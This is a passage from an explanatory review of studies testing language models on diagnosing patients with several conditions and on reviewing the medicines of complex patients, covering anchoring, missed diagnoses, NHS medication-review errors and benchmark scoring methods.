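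Gemini-3.8-Flash had the steepest fall, from 76% with one condition to 23% with two. If it diagnosed each condition independently with 76% accuracy, it would get both right for 0.76², or 58%, of the patients with two. The gap between 58% and 23% is only rough evidence that conditions interfere with each other, because patients with two conditions have a different mix of illnesses from patients with one, and their merged records are longer. The exact-set score also depends on how many conditions a model tends to name. When patients had only one condition, Gemini almost never added a wrong diagnosis to the right one. A model that tends to name few conditions will do well on those patients and badly on patients with two.

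The other five models all did at least as well on two conditions as the square of their single-condition score predicts. GPT-5.6, for example, scored 10% against a prediction of 9%. On ePOCT+, all six models, including Gemini, beat the prediction. This is probably because models that tend to name two conditions are right more often when the patient has two.

A better measure of interference is recall, the share of a patient's true conditions that the model names. If one condition didn't affect the diagnosis of another, recall would stay about the same however many conditions the patient had. When the models had the whole DDXPlus record, average recall fell from 89% for patients with one condition to 55% for patients with four. They found an average of 2.2 of the four conditions, instead of the 3.5 expected from their single-condition recall. In interviews, recall fell from 70% to 32%. This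 comparison assumes that the conditions in the larger sets are no harder to diagnose on their own.

Models scored lower when they had to conduct an interview than when they had the record, whatever the number of conditions. But averaged over the six models, the Jaccard score dropped by about the same amount between patients with one condition and patients with several in both settings. This varied by model, and for GPT-5.6 the drop was larger in interviews.

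### Whether the record contained the answer

Kesmen and colleagues tested whether the low scores could be explained by merged records that were too muddled for anyone to work out the conditions. They trained a simple statistical program, based on logistic regression, on 79,877 other patients from the DDXPlus generator. Given the same information as the language models had in the whole-record version, the program found the exact set of conditions for 99.5% of patients with one condition, 91.0% with two, 79.5% with three and 79.0% with four. Most records therefore contained enough information to identify every condition.

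However, the statistical program had a large advantage because it had learned from tens of thousands of examples exactly how CLIMB's generator links findings to conditions, while the language models had to rely on general medical knowledge. Its 79% is not an estimate of what a good doctor would score. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear whether the models did worse than a person would. Some of CLIMB's distinctions may also seem artificial to a doctor, who might reasonably treat laryngitis and viral pharyngitis in one patient as a single infection.

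Kesmen and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting, partly to save money. They cite evidence that reasoning doesn't prevent models from losing accuracy over a long conversation. But the whole-record version involves no conversation, so that evidence doesn't apply to it, and more reasoning might have raised those scores considerably.

A test that asks for a single diagnosis would hide the problem, because patients with two conditions would seem no harder than patients with one. When Kesmen and colleagues told Gemma-4 to interview the patient and then give only the most likely diagnosis, it named a true condition for 54% of patients with one condition and 56% of patients with two. Even when told how many conditions to look for, the models identified the exact set far less often as the number of conditions grew.

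### The same illness with and without a second one

The strongest evidence that a second condition interferes with the diagnosis of the first comes from a smaller experiment with 168 matched pairs of patients. One patient in each pair had one of seven respiratory illnesses, such as bronchitis or influenza. The other had the same illness plus another of the seven. Both patients began with the same complaint.

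GPT-5.6 interviewed all of these patients by choosing from a menu of 49 questions, with answers taken directly from the record. For comparison, Kesmen and colleagues built a decision tree from other generated patients. Each step of the tree used the question that had most reduced uncertainty about the diagnoses in those patients. GPT-5.6 found the exact set of diagnoses for 35.7% of patients with one illness and 17.3% of patients with two, compared with 92.9% and 81.5% for the tree. The tree used an average of 10 questions for one illness and 7.5 for two, while GPT-5.6 almost always used all 20 allowed.

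A model can miss an illness because it asks the wrong questions or because it misinterprets the answers. To tell these causes apart, Kesmen and colleagues gave the same sets of answers to GPT-5.6 and to a statistical classifier. The table shows how often each named the illness that both patients in a pair had.

| Answers supplied | Diagnosed by | Illness alone | With a second illness | Change in points (95% interval) |
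|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 77.4% | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| Full record | Classifier | 96.4% | 92.9% | −3.6 (−6.5 to −0.6) |
| Tree's questions | GPT-5.6 | 81.0% | 69.6% | −11.3 (−17.9 to −4.8) |
| Tree's questions | Classifier | 92.9% | 90.5% | −2.4 (−6.0 to 1.2) |
| GPT-5.6's questions | GPT-5.6 | 70.2% | 61.3% | −8.9 (−15.5 to −2.4) |
| GPT-5.6's questions | Classifier | 91.7% | 75.6% | −16.1 (−21.4 to −10.7) |

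The classifier lost little accuracy with the full record or the tree's questions, so the second illness rarely obscured the signs of the first. Given the same information, GPT-5.6 lost 8.9 points more than the classifier with the tree's questions (interval 1.8 to 16.1) and 4.8 points more with the full record, though the 4.8-point difference could be due to chance.

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 also asked worse questions when the patient had two illnesses. The classifier did well with the tree's questions but scored 16 points lower with GPT-5.6's. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that older models often asked poor questions too. Its reviewers examined 943 failed interviews by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless when lying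 flat.

The matched experiment used one model, one run and seven similar illnesses, so the size of the effect may be very different for conditions such as diabetes and heart failure.

### Anchoring on the first complaint

Anchoring means adjusting an early explanation too little when new information arrives. Doctors seem to do it too. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) covers 108,019 emergency visits by US veterans who had heart failure and were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lungs. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient, and 4.1% of these notes mentioned heart failure.

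Doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of patients whose notes mentioned heart failure and 13.4% of the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They diagnosed a clot during the visit in 0.08% of the first group and 0.23% of the second. Yet within 30 days, about the same share of each group had a clot diagnosis (1.2% and 1.1%). This suggests that the note delayed the diagnosis of some clots. However, patients in the first group may also have described their symptoms to the doctor in a way that suggested heart failure, so the note itself may not have been the cause.

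Kesmen and colleagues tested anchoring in models more directly, by changing the opening of the interview while keeping the patient the same. They created 195 patients with two equally severe conditions and had GPT-5.6 interview each patient twice. One interview opened with three findings from the first condition, and the other with three from the second. GPT-5.6 named the condition that opened the interview 65% of the time and the other condition 32% of the time. Most often, in 47% of interviews, its final answer included the opening condition but not the other, and it included both in only 17%. Gemma-4 had a smaller gap, at 58% and 41%.

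Three findings that all point to one condition are a strong hint, but the effect also appeared in CLIMB interviews, most of which open with a single complaint. The researchers studied interviews with 54 patients whose conditions were equally severe. After each question, they gave the transcript so far to a fresh copy of the model and asked which diagnoses the transcript supported. Across four models, the opening condition was ahead of the other by 8 percentage points at the start and by 16 at the end (interval 2 to 29). The fresh copy could not see what the interviewing model had suspected, so the gap probably grew because the interviewer's questions favoured the opening condition.

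A different opening can help the model find the second condition. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 interviewed 97 patients whose two conditions shared some symptoms. When the opening included two shared symptoms instead of two that belonged only to the first condition, GPT-5.6 named the second condition in 51% of interviews, compared with 37% (interval for the increase, 4 to 24 points). But it often named the second condition in place of the first. The share of interviews in which it named both rose only from 27% to 32%, which could be chance.

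If the same pattern holds for long-term diseases, the 78-year-old's question is a difficult case because it begins by mentioning a knee, which suggests arthritis but not a heart problem.

Stronger models may anchor less. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. Each case had three rounds, and the models had to request test results one at a time. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, it failed to reach a fully correct one by the last round 66% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These counts are small. The last round also required a more precise diagnosis than the first, so some of the failures were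 missing details rather than anchoring. CLIMB included no Claude models, and OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.6, so CLIMB's results may understate what the best models of December 2026 can do.

### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists describe a related error called satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality in an image makes a person less likely to find another. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, it can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading errors. The original explanation was that people stop looking once they have found something. Two others are that people start looking for more of the same thing and that the first discovery uses up attention and memory. Adamo and colleagues found some support for all three, but the evidence for early stopping was mixed.

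A newer experiment supports the early-stopping explanation. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked people to find faint faces hidden in pictures of forests, as a stand-in for abnormalities in a scan. Sixty people without medical training found the harder faces 58.3% of the time when they appeared alone, but 48.1% when the picture also contained an easier one. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. When the untrained participants missed the harder face, they had searched for almost four seconds less if they had already found an easier one. Those who generally searched longer after finding a face missed fewer second faces.

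Stopping early does not fully explain why language models miss conditions. In CLIMB's ordinary interviews, GPT-5.6 stopped after a median of seven questions out of a possible 20. Kesmen and colleagues made it continue to 20 and checked after each question which conditions it would name. At the end, it named an average of 1.3 correct conditions for patients with two, 1.4 for patients with three and 1.9 for patients with four. It mostly added wrong diagnoses during the extra questions, so its Jaccard score did not rise. Four other models showed the same pattern. For patients with only one condition, the extra questions reduced those four models' share of exact answers from 25% after three questions to 15% at the end.

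The models kept asking about the condition they already suspected, and more questions help only if they concern the missing one. Stopping early is therefore not the main reason these models miss the second condition.

Better instructions may help a little. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) studied premature closure, or committing to a conclusion before there is enough information. When they removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, five models still chose a wrong answer 55% to 81% of the time. Instructions that emphasised safety reduced these errors in all five models but did not eliminate them. The models in CLIMB were already instructed to look for more than one condition, and GPT-5.6 still usually missed one.

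### From a missed diagnosis to unsafe advice

CLIMB doesn't test treatment, and a missed diagnosis is not always dangerous. The exact-set score counts a missed sore throat the same as a missed case of severe pneumonia. A model can also give safe advice without the right diagnosis. It could tell the 78-year-old to see a doctor about the swollen ankles and breathlessness, and not to take ibuprofen until then.

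Many older patients also know their diagnoses or have them in their medical records. A model advising such a patient doesn't have to infer heart failure from symptoms, but it may still have to ask about it, because patients often leave out facts that affect which medicines are safe. CLIMB is most relevant to patients with an undiagnosed condition, and to new symptoms that a known disease seems to explain. The veterans in Ly and colleagues' study who had both heart failure and a blood clot were patients of this kind.

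## Reviewing the medicines of complex patients

Even when all of a patient's diagnoses are on record, someone still has to work out whether the patient's medicines are suitable. In a medication review, the reviewer has to read the whole record without being told which drug to worry about, decide which problems matter, and propose changes that don't cause new ones.

### A test on 277 NHS patients

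*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on this task with the records of real patients in north-west England. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Because anyone can download the model, they could run it inside the secure system that holds the records.

The model received each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital visits in date order. The records contained only coded entries, without doctors' free-text notes. The model had no drug reference or guidelines and could not request more information. It had to determine whether the patient's medicines needed changing, list the problems with evidence from the record, and propose an action.

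Normand and colleagues began with 300 patients in three equal groups. The first group had been exposed to a known prescribing hazard, such as a beta blocker in someone with asthma. The second group had no such hazard but was similar in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with their doctor. The third group came from the remaining patients without a hazard, and the model had flagged half of them. After excluding 23 patients, mostly for poor data, an experienced clinician reviewed the other 277 with the model's answers on screen.

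| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem that needed action | 206 |
| Model also flagged the patient | 206 (100%) |
| Model identified all the problems correctly | 121 (59%) |
| Model also proposed the right action | 71 (34%) |
| Clinician found no problem | 71 |
| Model also found no problem | 59 (83%) |

The model was fully right about 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), 71 with a problem and 59 without. That percentage depends on how many patients in the sample had no problem. Among patients with a problem, the model was fully right for only about a third.

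Most of the other answers were partly right. The model correctly identified at least one problem in each of the 206 patients who had one. For 57 of them it also listed incorrect problems, and for 28 it listed only correct problems but missed at least one. It identified the problems correctly in the remaining 121 patients, but the action it proposed was partly right for 46 of them and wrong for four.

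The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clinician could see the model's answers. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten more times on each patient. It flagged the patients it had originally flagged in 96.4% of these runs, but repeated its original "no problem" verdicts in only 62.9%. The clinician had agreed with all of those "no problem" verdicts, including the ones the model later reversed.

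The model's first run matched the clinician's decision on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of patients. Normand and colleagues estimate that later runs would have matched it in 87.8%. They attribute the difference of 7.9 percentage points to the clinician's anchoring on what the model had said. A clinician who had not seen the first answer should agree with it about as often as with a later one.

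The clinician may also have used a low threshold for what counts as a problem. The model flagged 46% of patients without a known hazard, and the clinician agreed with nine in ten of the flags checked. If both were right, about 42% of these adults, including young and mostly healthy ones, would need some action on their medicines.

### Failures of context and failures of fact

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds.

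| Kind of failure | Number | Example of the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Stop a contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether the patient is still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Add a blood pressure drug for an 82-year-old, despite her frailty and risk of falls |
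| Misunderstanding how UK care works | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets that together make up a dose no single tablet provides |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Treat a brand of angina drug as if it contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Taking unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stop metformin in a patient with weak kidneys and poorly controlled diabetes, without suggesting a replacement |

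They describe 153 of the 178 errors (86%) as failures of context and the other 25 (14%) as failures of fact. Two of their cases show how a model can have the relevant knowledge and still give bad advice.

In one case, a patient took methotrexate for a rheumatic disease and the anti-inflammatory naproxen. Methotrexate suppresses the immune system and leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Naproxen can slow its removal, and too much methotrexate damages the bone marrow. The model recognised this interaction, then recommended withholding methotrexate until the patient had received advice about drinking less alcohol. The clinician objected that withholding the drug could bring back a serious disease, and that the decision needed a rheumatologist. The model would still have correctly answered an exam question on whether the two drugs interact.

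The other patient was a very frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure, narrowed coronary arteries and chronic kidney disease. Nine months earlier she had stopped aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker. The model listed each missing drug as a problem and recommended restarting all four. Guidelines for her heart conditions support these drugs, so a test that scored answers on whether they followed each guideline could have rewarded this one. But the clinician judged that stopping them was appropriate care near the end of her life, when comfort matters more than preventing a future heart attack.

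The model's instructions already told it to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, and not to call for action over missing preventive drugs in very frail people. They also explained that doctors often prescribe two tablet strengths to make up one dose, but the model still mistook such prescriptions for errors.

The methotrexate case is weaker evidence against the model, because its instructions discouraged the answer the clinician wanted. They required a specific action that would resolve the problem, and a referral to a specialist did not count unless it specified what needed to happen. Normand and colleagues wrote them this way to stop the model from just telling everyone to seek medical advice, and acknowledge that this may have made it overconfident. Some of the 51 failures to gather information may therefore come from the design of the test, and a model that could ask questions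 might have avoided them.

In another case, an 82-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease took a diuretic and an angiotensin receptor blocker, and rubbed an anti-inflammatory gel on painful joints or muscles. The model told her to stop the gel immediately because of the risk of kidney injury. The clinician marked the warning as an error. A similar warning would be right for the 78-year-old with the painful knee, who is at risk from the same three kinds of drug, but much less of the anti-inflammatory enters the blood from a gel than from a tablet. For the 78-year-old, a gel might be a reasonable alternative to ibuprofen tablets.

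The split between failures of context (86%) and failures of fact (14%) is also less clear than it looks. In one case, the model advised a lower dose of the blood thinner apixaban because of a kidney test result, although the rule for that dose also requires old age or low body weight. In another, it suggested replacing two perindopril tablets with a single 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist. Normand and colleagues count both as failures of context, but both involve a wrong fact. Still, 64 of the 153 failures of context would have to be reclassified as failures of fact to make the two groups equal, so their main conclusion probably holds for this model and this task.

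### Lower scores for patients on more medicines

Normand and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 to compare simple and complex patients. The score combined the F1 for identifying problems with credit for the proposed action. Its mean was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

Scores also fell with the patient's age and with the number of chronic disease registers their doctor had listed them on, a rough count of their diseases. The correlations with score were −0.28 for both the number of medicines and the number of diseases, and −0.25 for age. But older patients tend to have more diseases and take more medicines, and when the researchers included all three measures in one analysis, none had a clear effect of its own. The number of medicines came closest, with a p-value of 0.055.

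This is evidence that the model did worse on complex patients, but not that interactions were the reason. Patients on few medicines are probably more likely to have nothing wrong, and the model did far better on patients with nothing wrong. Longer records might also cause errors. The three measures together explained only 10% of the variation in scores, so most of it came from something else.

Some of it was due to chance. A second model scored the ten repeated runs, and the gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55. A review of the same patient could therefore be mostly right in one run and mostly wrong in the next.

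### How harmful the errors were, and whether they were errors

A clinician also rated the harm that would probably result if someone followed each faulty recommendation without checking it. The ratings were no harm for 48.3% of the failures, mild harm for 43.5%, and moderate harm for 7.5%. Moderate harm meant that the patient would need further treatment or suffer permanent harm.

Only one failure was potentially severe. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation had started verapamil, which slows the heart but can make heart failure worse. The model recommended stopping it at once. It was right about the conflict with heart failure, but verapamil may have been controlling her heart rate. The clinician wanted to find out why she took it and discuss a safer replacement before stopping it.

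These ratings are reassuring, but they apply to changes in long-term medicines, where there is often time to notice a mistake. An error about an emergency treatment could do more damage. Normand and colleagues caution that the low rate of severe harm may reflect the task more than the model's safety.

The study's largest weakness is that its reference answers came from one clinician, and at least one answer looks wrong. The model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. The clinician marked this as an error because her estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 7.8%, below the 10% at which UK guidelines advise a statin. But that threshold is for people who don't yet have cardiovascular disease. Patients with ischaemic heart disease should normally be offered a statin whatever their risk score, so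 the model was right to suggest one unless the diagnosis in her record was mistaken.

The clinician also disagreed with published safety rules in some patients, and thought that 22 of the 73 patients whose records matched one of these rules did not need action on that hazard. They agreed with the rule on beta blockers in people with asthma for six of ten patients, and with the rule on anti-inflammatories in people with a stomach ulcer for all nine. A second reviewer might have disagreed with some of these judgements and with some of the 178 failures.

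### Planted traps in patients with kidney disease

Invented patients make the reference answer easier to control, because researchers decide which problems each patient has. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients*, published in May 2026, used 50 invented patients with chronic kidney disease (CKD). Each took eight to 12 medicines, and the researchers planted at least two traps per case. Kidney specialists settled the reference answers. Five models reviewed every case three times, without a list of answers to choose from.

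Four of the five models were newer than the one in the NHS study, but each still missed between 22% and 48% of the items that the researchers considered critical for safety. F1, which also penalizes false alarms, ranged from 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 Fast, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 in between.

Across all five models, the detection rate for drug combinations that raise potassium dangerously was only 33%. These are true interaction cases, because advanced kidney disease reduces potassium excretion and so makes a pair such as ramipril and spironolactone more dangerous. The models detected only 11% of timing errors with phosphate binders, which have to be taken with food to work.

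The models also differed in how often they made things up. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for DeepSeek R1, the oldest of the five models. The researchers report false dose limits and non-existent guidelines, some of which may have come from DeepSeek R1.

No doctors or pharmacists took the test, so it is unclear how many of the traps they would have found. An open answer can also leave out something the model knows and would have mentioned if asked. Because the researchers did not test each trap in an otherwise simple patient, the results can't show how much the models' performance depended on the number of diseases and drugs.

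A similar test gave much better results. *Boundary-Specific Failure Modes and Safety Trade-offs of Large Language Models*, also from May 2026, tested whether four models would detect that an invented kidney patient lacked a drug that protects the kidneys. When clear rules called for such a drug (an SGLT2 inhibitor or finerenone), every model detected the omission in 97% to 100% of cases.

The models disagreed about starting an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug in patients whose kidneys had almost failed (an eGFR below 15). Grok 4.1 Fast identified the drug as missing in 85% of these cases, GPT-5.4 in 55%, and Gemini and DeepSeek in 10%. The researchers call this a grey area and set their own rule for when the drug counted as missing, so a low figure may reflect reasonable caution. They also found 52 instances of incorrect reasoning, of which 31 (60%) were factual errors about drugs. The equivalent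 figure in the NHS study was 14% of failures, so the balance between factual and contextual errors seems to depend heavily on the task and on how researchers classify the errors.

### Where models beat pharmacists

Models have outperformed pharmacists in an exam on prescription errors. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 hospital pharmacists and a range of models on 100 questions from Chinese textbooks for clinical pharmacists.

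On 51 questions with one correct option, Grok-4 scored 94.1%, while the most senior of three grades of pharmacist averaged 90.2%. On ten questions with several correct options, the best model got eight completely right and the pharmacists averaged about two. The other 39 questions required a written answer that named the type of error and suggested what to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on these, with 0.431 out of 1, compared with 0.322 for the most senior pharmacists and 0.245 for the most junior.

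The exam put the pharmacists at a disadvantage. They had two hours for 100 questions and, unlike at work, could not look anything up. Only three of them were in the most senior grade. The textbooks may also have been in the models' training data. Even so, a low score does not necessarily mean that a model is worse than a person. The best model scored only 0.431 on the written answers, but no group of pharmacists scored higher under the same scoring.

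The gap between multiple-choice and written answers matters more for judging benchmarks. Grok-4 scored 94.1% when it chose from a list of options and 0.390 when it wrote the answer itself. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a written answer got zero if it named the wrong type of error and was otherwise scored partly on how closely its wording matched the reference. But a list of options also makes the task easier by showing the model what kinds of problem to consider.

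In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacy competition and asked them to identify every problem, with no answer options to choose from. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems. In April 2026, Kimi found the most, at 70%, and ChatGPT the fewest, at 45%, but the ChatGPT version was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

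The chatbots varied even more in detecting the 33 drug interactions, from 30% for ChatGPT and Doubao to 73% for Qwen. These rates don't account for false alarms, so a chatbot that listed every conceivable problem could have scored very well.

### Listing medicines is easier than reviewing them

A model might fail at medication review simply because it loses track of a long list of drugs. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested this by giving models the prescription records of 200 synthetic patients and asking which medicines were active. Each patient had between one and 16, and the records stated whether each prescription was active, so the models only had to find the right entries and copy the names.

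Small models missed more medicines as the lists grew. Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), found 96% of the medicines for patients on one medicine and 24% for patients on 11. The 24% figure may be based on few patients, since the median was five medicines. Llama-3.1-8B still found about 80% for patients on ten or more. Llama-3.3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, found almost all of them even for patients on 16. The number of years a record covered made no difference to any model's results.

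The layout of the record also affected the results. Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.72 with the raw computer format to 0.91 with plain sentences that listed the active medicines first. Llama-3.3-70B did best with the raw format. When the entries were in date order, it got no medicines right for 25 of the 200 patients, mostly because it added a code to the drug names and Pator required an exact match.

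Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, so losing items from a list of this length is unlikely to be the main problem for the best models of December 2026. But copying a list requires no medical judgement. The table shows how the tasks differ.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listing medicines (Pator) | Copy the drugs marked as active | 99% of medicines found (Llama-3.3-70B) |
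| Choice questions (Yang and colleagues) | Pick the correct option | 94% correct (Grok-4) |
| Prescription check (Huang and colleagues) | List every problem in a short prescription | 70% of problems found (Kimi) |
| Open review (Normand and colleagues) | Find every problem in a full record and propose the right action, without false alarms | 47% of patients fully right (gpt-oss-120b) |

The models and scores differ too, so the table can't show exactly how much harder each task is. The NHS study allows a closer comparison within one model. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that a known prescribing hazard needed action. The model found that hazard in 43 of them and proposed a suitable response in 40, or 77%. Among all patients with a problem, where the model had to find everything that was wrong, it was fully right about only 34%. A benchmark that tested only for known hazards would therefore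 have given this model a much higher score than a full review did.

### False alarms

A model can avoid omissions by warning about everything, but then the important warnings are hard to find. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Turkey in September 2025. They asked only for interactions serious enough to warrant changing the treatment or avoiding the combination, and compared the answers with the interaction checker in UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians.

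GPT-5 gave 726 warnings, about seven per patient. UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 of them (48%) and rated only 80 (11%) as serious. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated as major. Hundreds of GPT-5's extra warnings are unlikely to have been serious dangers missing from UpToDate, although UpToDate is not always right and the researchers chose not to count some deliberate combinations as interactions.

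The paper's summary figures are less useful. The reported sensitivity of 69.8% measures how often GPT-5 and UpToDate gave the same severity label, not how many interactions GPT-5 found. The paper also says that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious interaction according to UpToDate, but gives the median number of interactions as zero, and these can't both be true.

*MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 16 studies in which prescribers overrode 90% of the interaction alerts from their software. If a model adds several unnecessary warnings per patient, a clinician may overlook the one about potassium.

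### Older and newer models

Some recent publications describe models that are now very old. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* appeared in November 2025 but tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2 in autumn 2023. Each model wrote medication plans for seven invented intensive-care patients, and seven specialist pharmacists judged every plan. The pharmacists reported a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4's plans and 57.1% of their reviews of Claude-2's.

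Those rates are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The study is more useful as evidence of how much experts disagree. Seven pharmacists judged each of the seven cases, and they rated GPT-4's plans life-threatening eight times, all in the same three cases. In the other 13 of the 21 ratings for those cases, the pharmacist saw no threat to life in a plan that at least one colleague considered life-threatening.

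The NHS study also used a model, gpt-oss-120b, that was well below the best of its time, because the secure system could not run the largest models. Three smaller models did worse, including MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine. But the reference answers came from the clinician's comments on gpt-oss-120b's reviews, which may have favoured that model in the comparison. Making gpt-oss-120b reason for longer did not raise its score.

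The newest models with published results on this kind of open review seem to be from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

Extra tools may also help. Wang and colleagues built a system called ATLAS that organises guideline evidence into a map of drug and disease conflicts and asks the patient about missing facts. On a set of European multimorbidity cases, its all-parts score was 54 percentage points higher than that of the best commercial model working alone. The same team built and tested the system, so others should repeat the comparison. But a gain that large suggests that systems built around language models can score much higher than the models do alone.

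A clinician would probably check the model's proposals. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) cites a study in which a model and a physician together detected more medication errors than either did alone. The order in which they review the record may matter, though. The clinician in the NHS study, who saw the model's answer before deciding, never found a problem in a patient the model had cleared. A clinician who reviews the record before reading the model's answer would be less likely to miss the same problems as the model.

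## Comparing the same models on one disease and on several

The NHS study found lower scores for patients on more medicines, but it couldn't show whether interactions were the reason. Another approach is to give the same models some cases with one disease and some with several. If scores are lower on the cases with several diseases, interactions between the diseases may be the cause, or those cases may be harder for some other reason.

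### Three test sets

Wang and colleagues ran such a comparison in August 2026, with three sets of invented patients:

- The first has 612 cases with one disease (diabetes, heart failure or chronic kidney disease). The reference answers come from American and international treatment guidelines.
- The second has 201 older patients with several diseases. The answers come from European and American guidance for older people, including the Beers and STOPP/START lists.
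- The third, GeriMedBench, has 76 patients with several diseases and uses Korean and Japanese guidance. The opening description leaves out facts that affect safety, and the model may ask up to three questions before it answers.

The table gives the all-parts scores. It includes ATLAS, the team's own system.

| All parts correct (%) | One disease | Several diseases | Several diseases, facts hidden |
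|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.6 | 38.3 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2 | 34.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.5 | 32.3 | 2.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with guideline search | 56.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| ATLAS | 94.1 | 92.0 | 23.7 |

The three commercial models lost 44 to 54 points between the first set and the second. In the third set, they got six, four and two of the 76 cases fully right.

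The single-disease score did not predict the other two scores well. MedGemma beat GPT-5 on one disease but got almost nothing fully right on several diseases.

### What counts as fully right

An answer has six parts:

1. The recommendation names a suitable treatment.
2. The avoidance part names the drugs this patient should not take.
3. The caution part gives any monitoring, dose limit or time limit.
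4. The alternative part offers a safer substitute for an excluded drug.
5. The final plan recommends nothing unsafe.
6. Each claim follows from the patient's facts and the guidelines.

If $c_{ik}$ is 1 when part $k$ of case $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the all-parts score over $N$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{k=1}^{6} c_{ik}$$

The product is 1 only if all six parts are correct. Wang and colleagues give the example of an older person with knee pain and chronic kidney disease. A full answer recommends paracetamol (acetaminophen), rules out ibuprofen and similar drugs, says what to monitor, and offers another option, such as treatment without drugs. A model that said only "take paracetamol, not ibuprofen" would fail the case even though its advice was safe.

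The paper also reports a weighted safety score, which gives partial credit:

$$0.25\,R_{\text{avoid}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{rec}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{caution}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{alt}} + 0.15\,T + 0.10\,(1 - U)$$

Each $R$ is the recall for one part. $T$ is the share of answers with valid evidence, and $U$ is the share with an unsafe recommendation. The result is multiplied by 100.

On this score, the drop from one disease to several is much smaller. Gemini fell from 97.8 to 82.6, Claude from 95.2 to 82.3, and GPT-5 from 94.8 to 71.4. Neither score measures harm directly. The all-parts score counts a missing blood test the same as a dangerous drug, and the weighted score deducts at most 10 points specifically for unsafe recommendations.

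### Incomplete answers and dangerous ones

The separate parts show where the models failed on the 201 cases with several diseases. The middle three rows give F1.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 | MedGemma 27B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs to avoid, recall (%) | 99.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 92.5 | 87.6 |
| Recommendation, F1 (%) | 63.7 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 60.4 | 78.4 |
| Cautions, F1 (%) | 70.7 | 46.8 | 41.3 | 57.2 | 42.3 |
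| Alternatives, F1 (%) | 80.6 | 85.3 | 49.1 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Unsafe recommendation (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.4 |

The commercial models almost always named the forbidden drugs, and only one of their 603 answers contained an unsafe recommendation. MedGemma made 15 unsafe recommendations and Mistral Small 25. Claude was weakest on cautions, GPT-5 on cautions and alternatives, and Gemini on the recommendation itself.

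F1 alone can't show whether a model left things out or added too much, but the weighted score uses recall. Subtracting the score's known terms leaves the average recall for recommendations, cautions and alternatives together, which is about 66% for Gemini and Claude and 43% for GPT-5. With the same weighting, average F1 on these parts was 71% for Gemini, 75% for Claude and 55% for GPT-5. Recall was lower than F1 for all three models, which suggests that their errors were more often omissions than additions.

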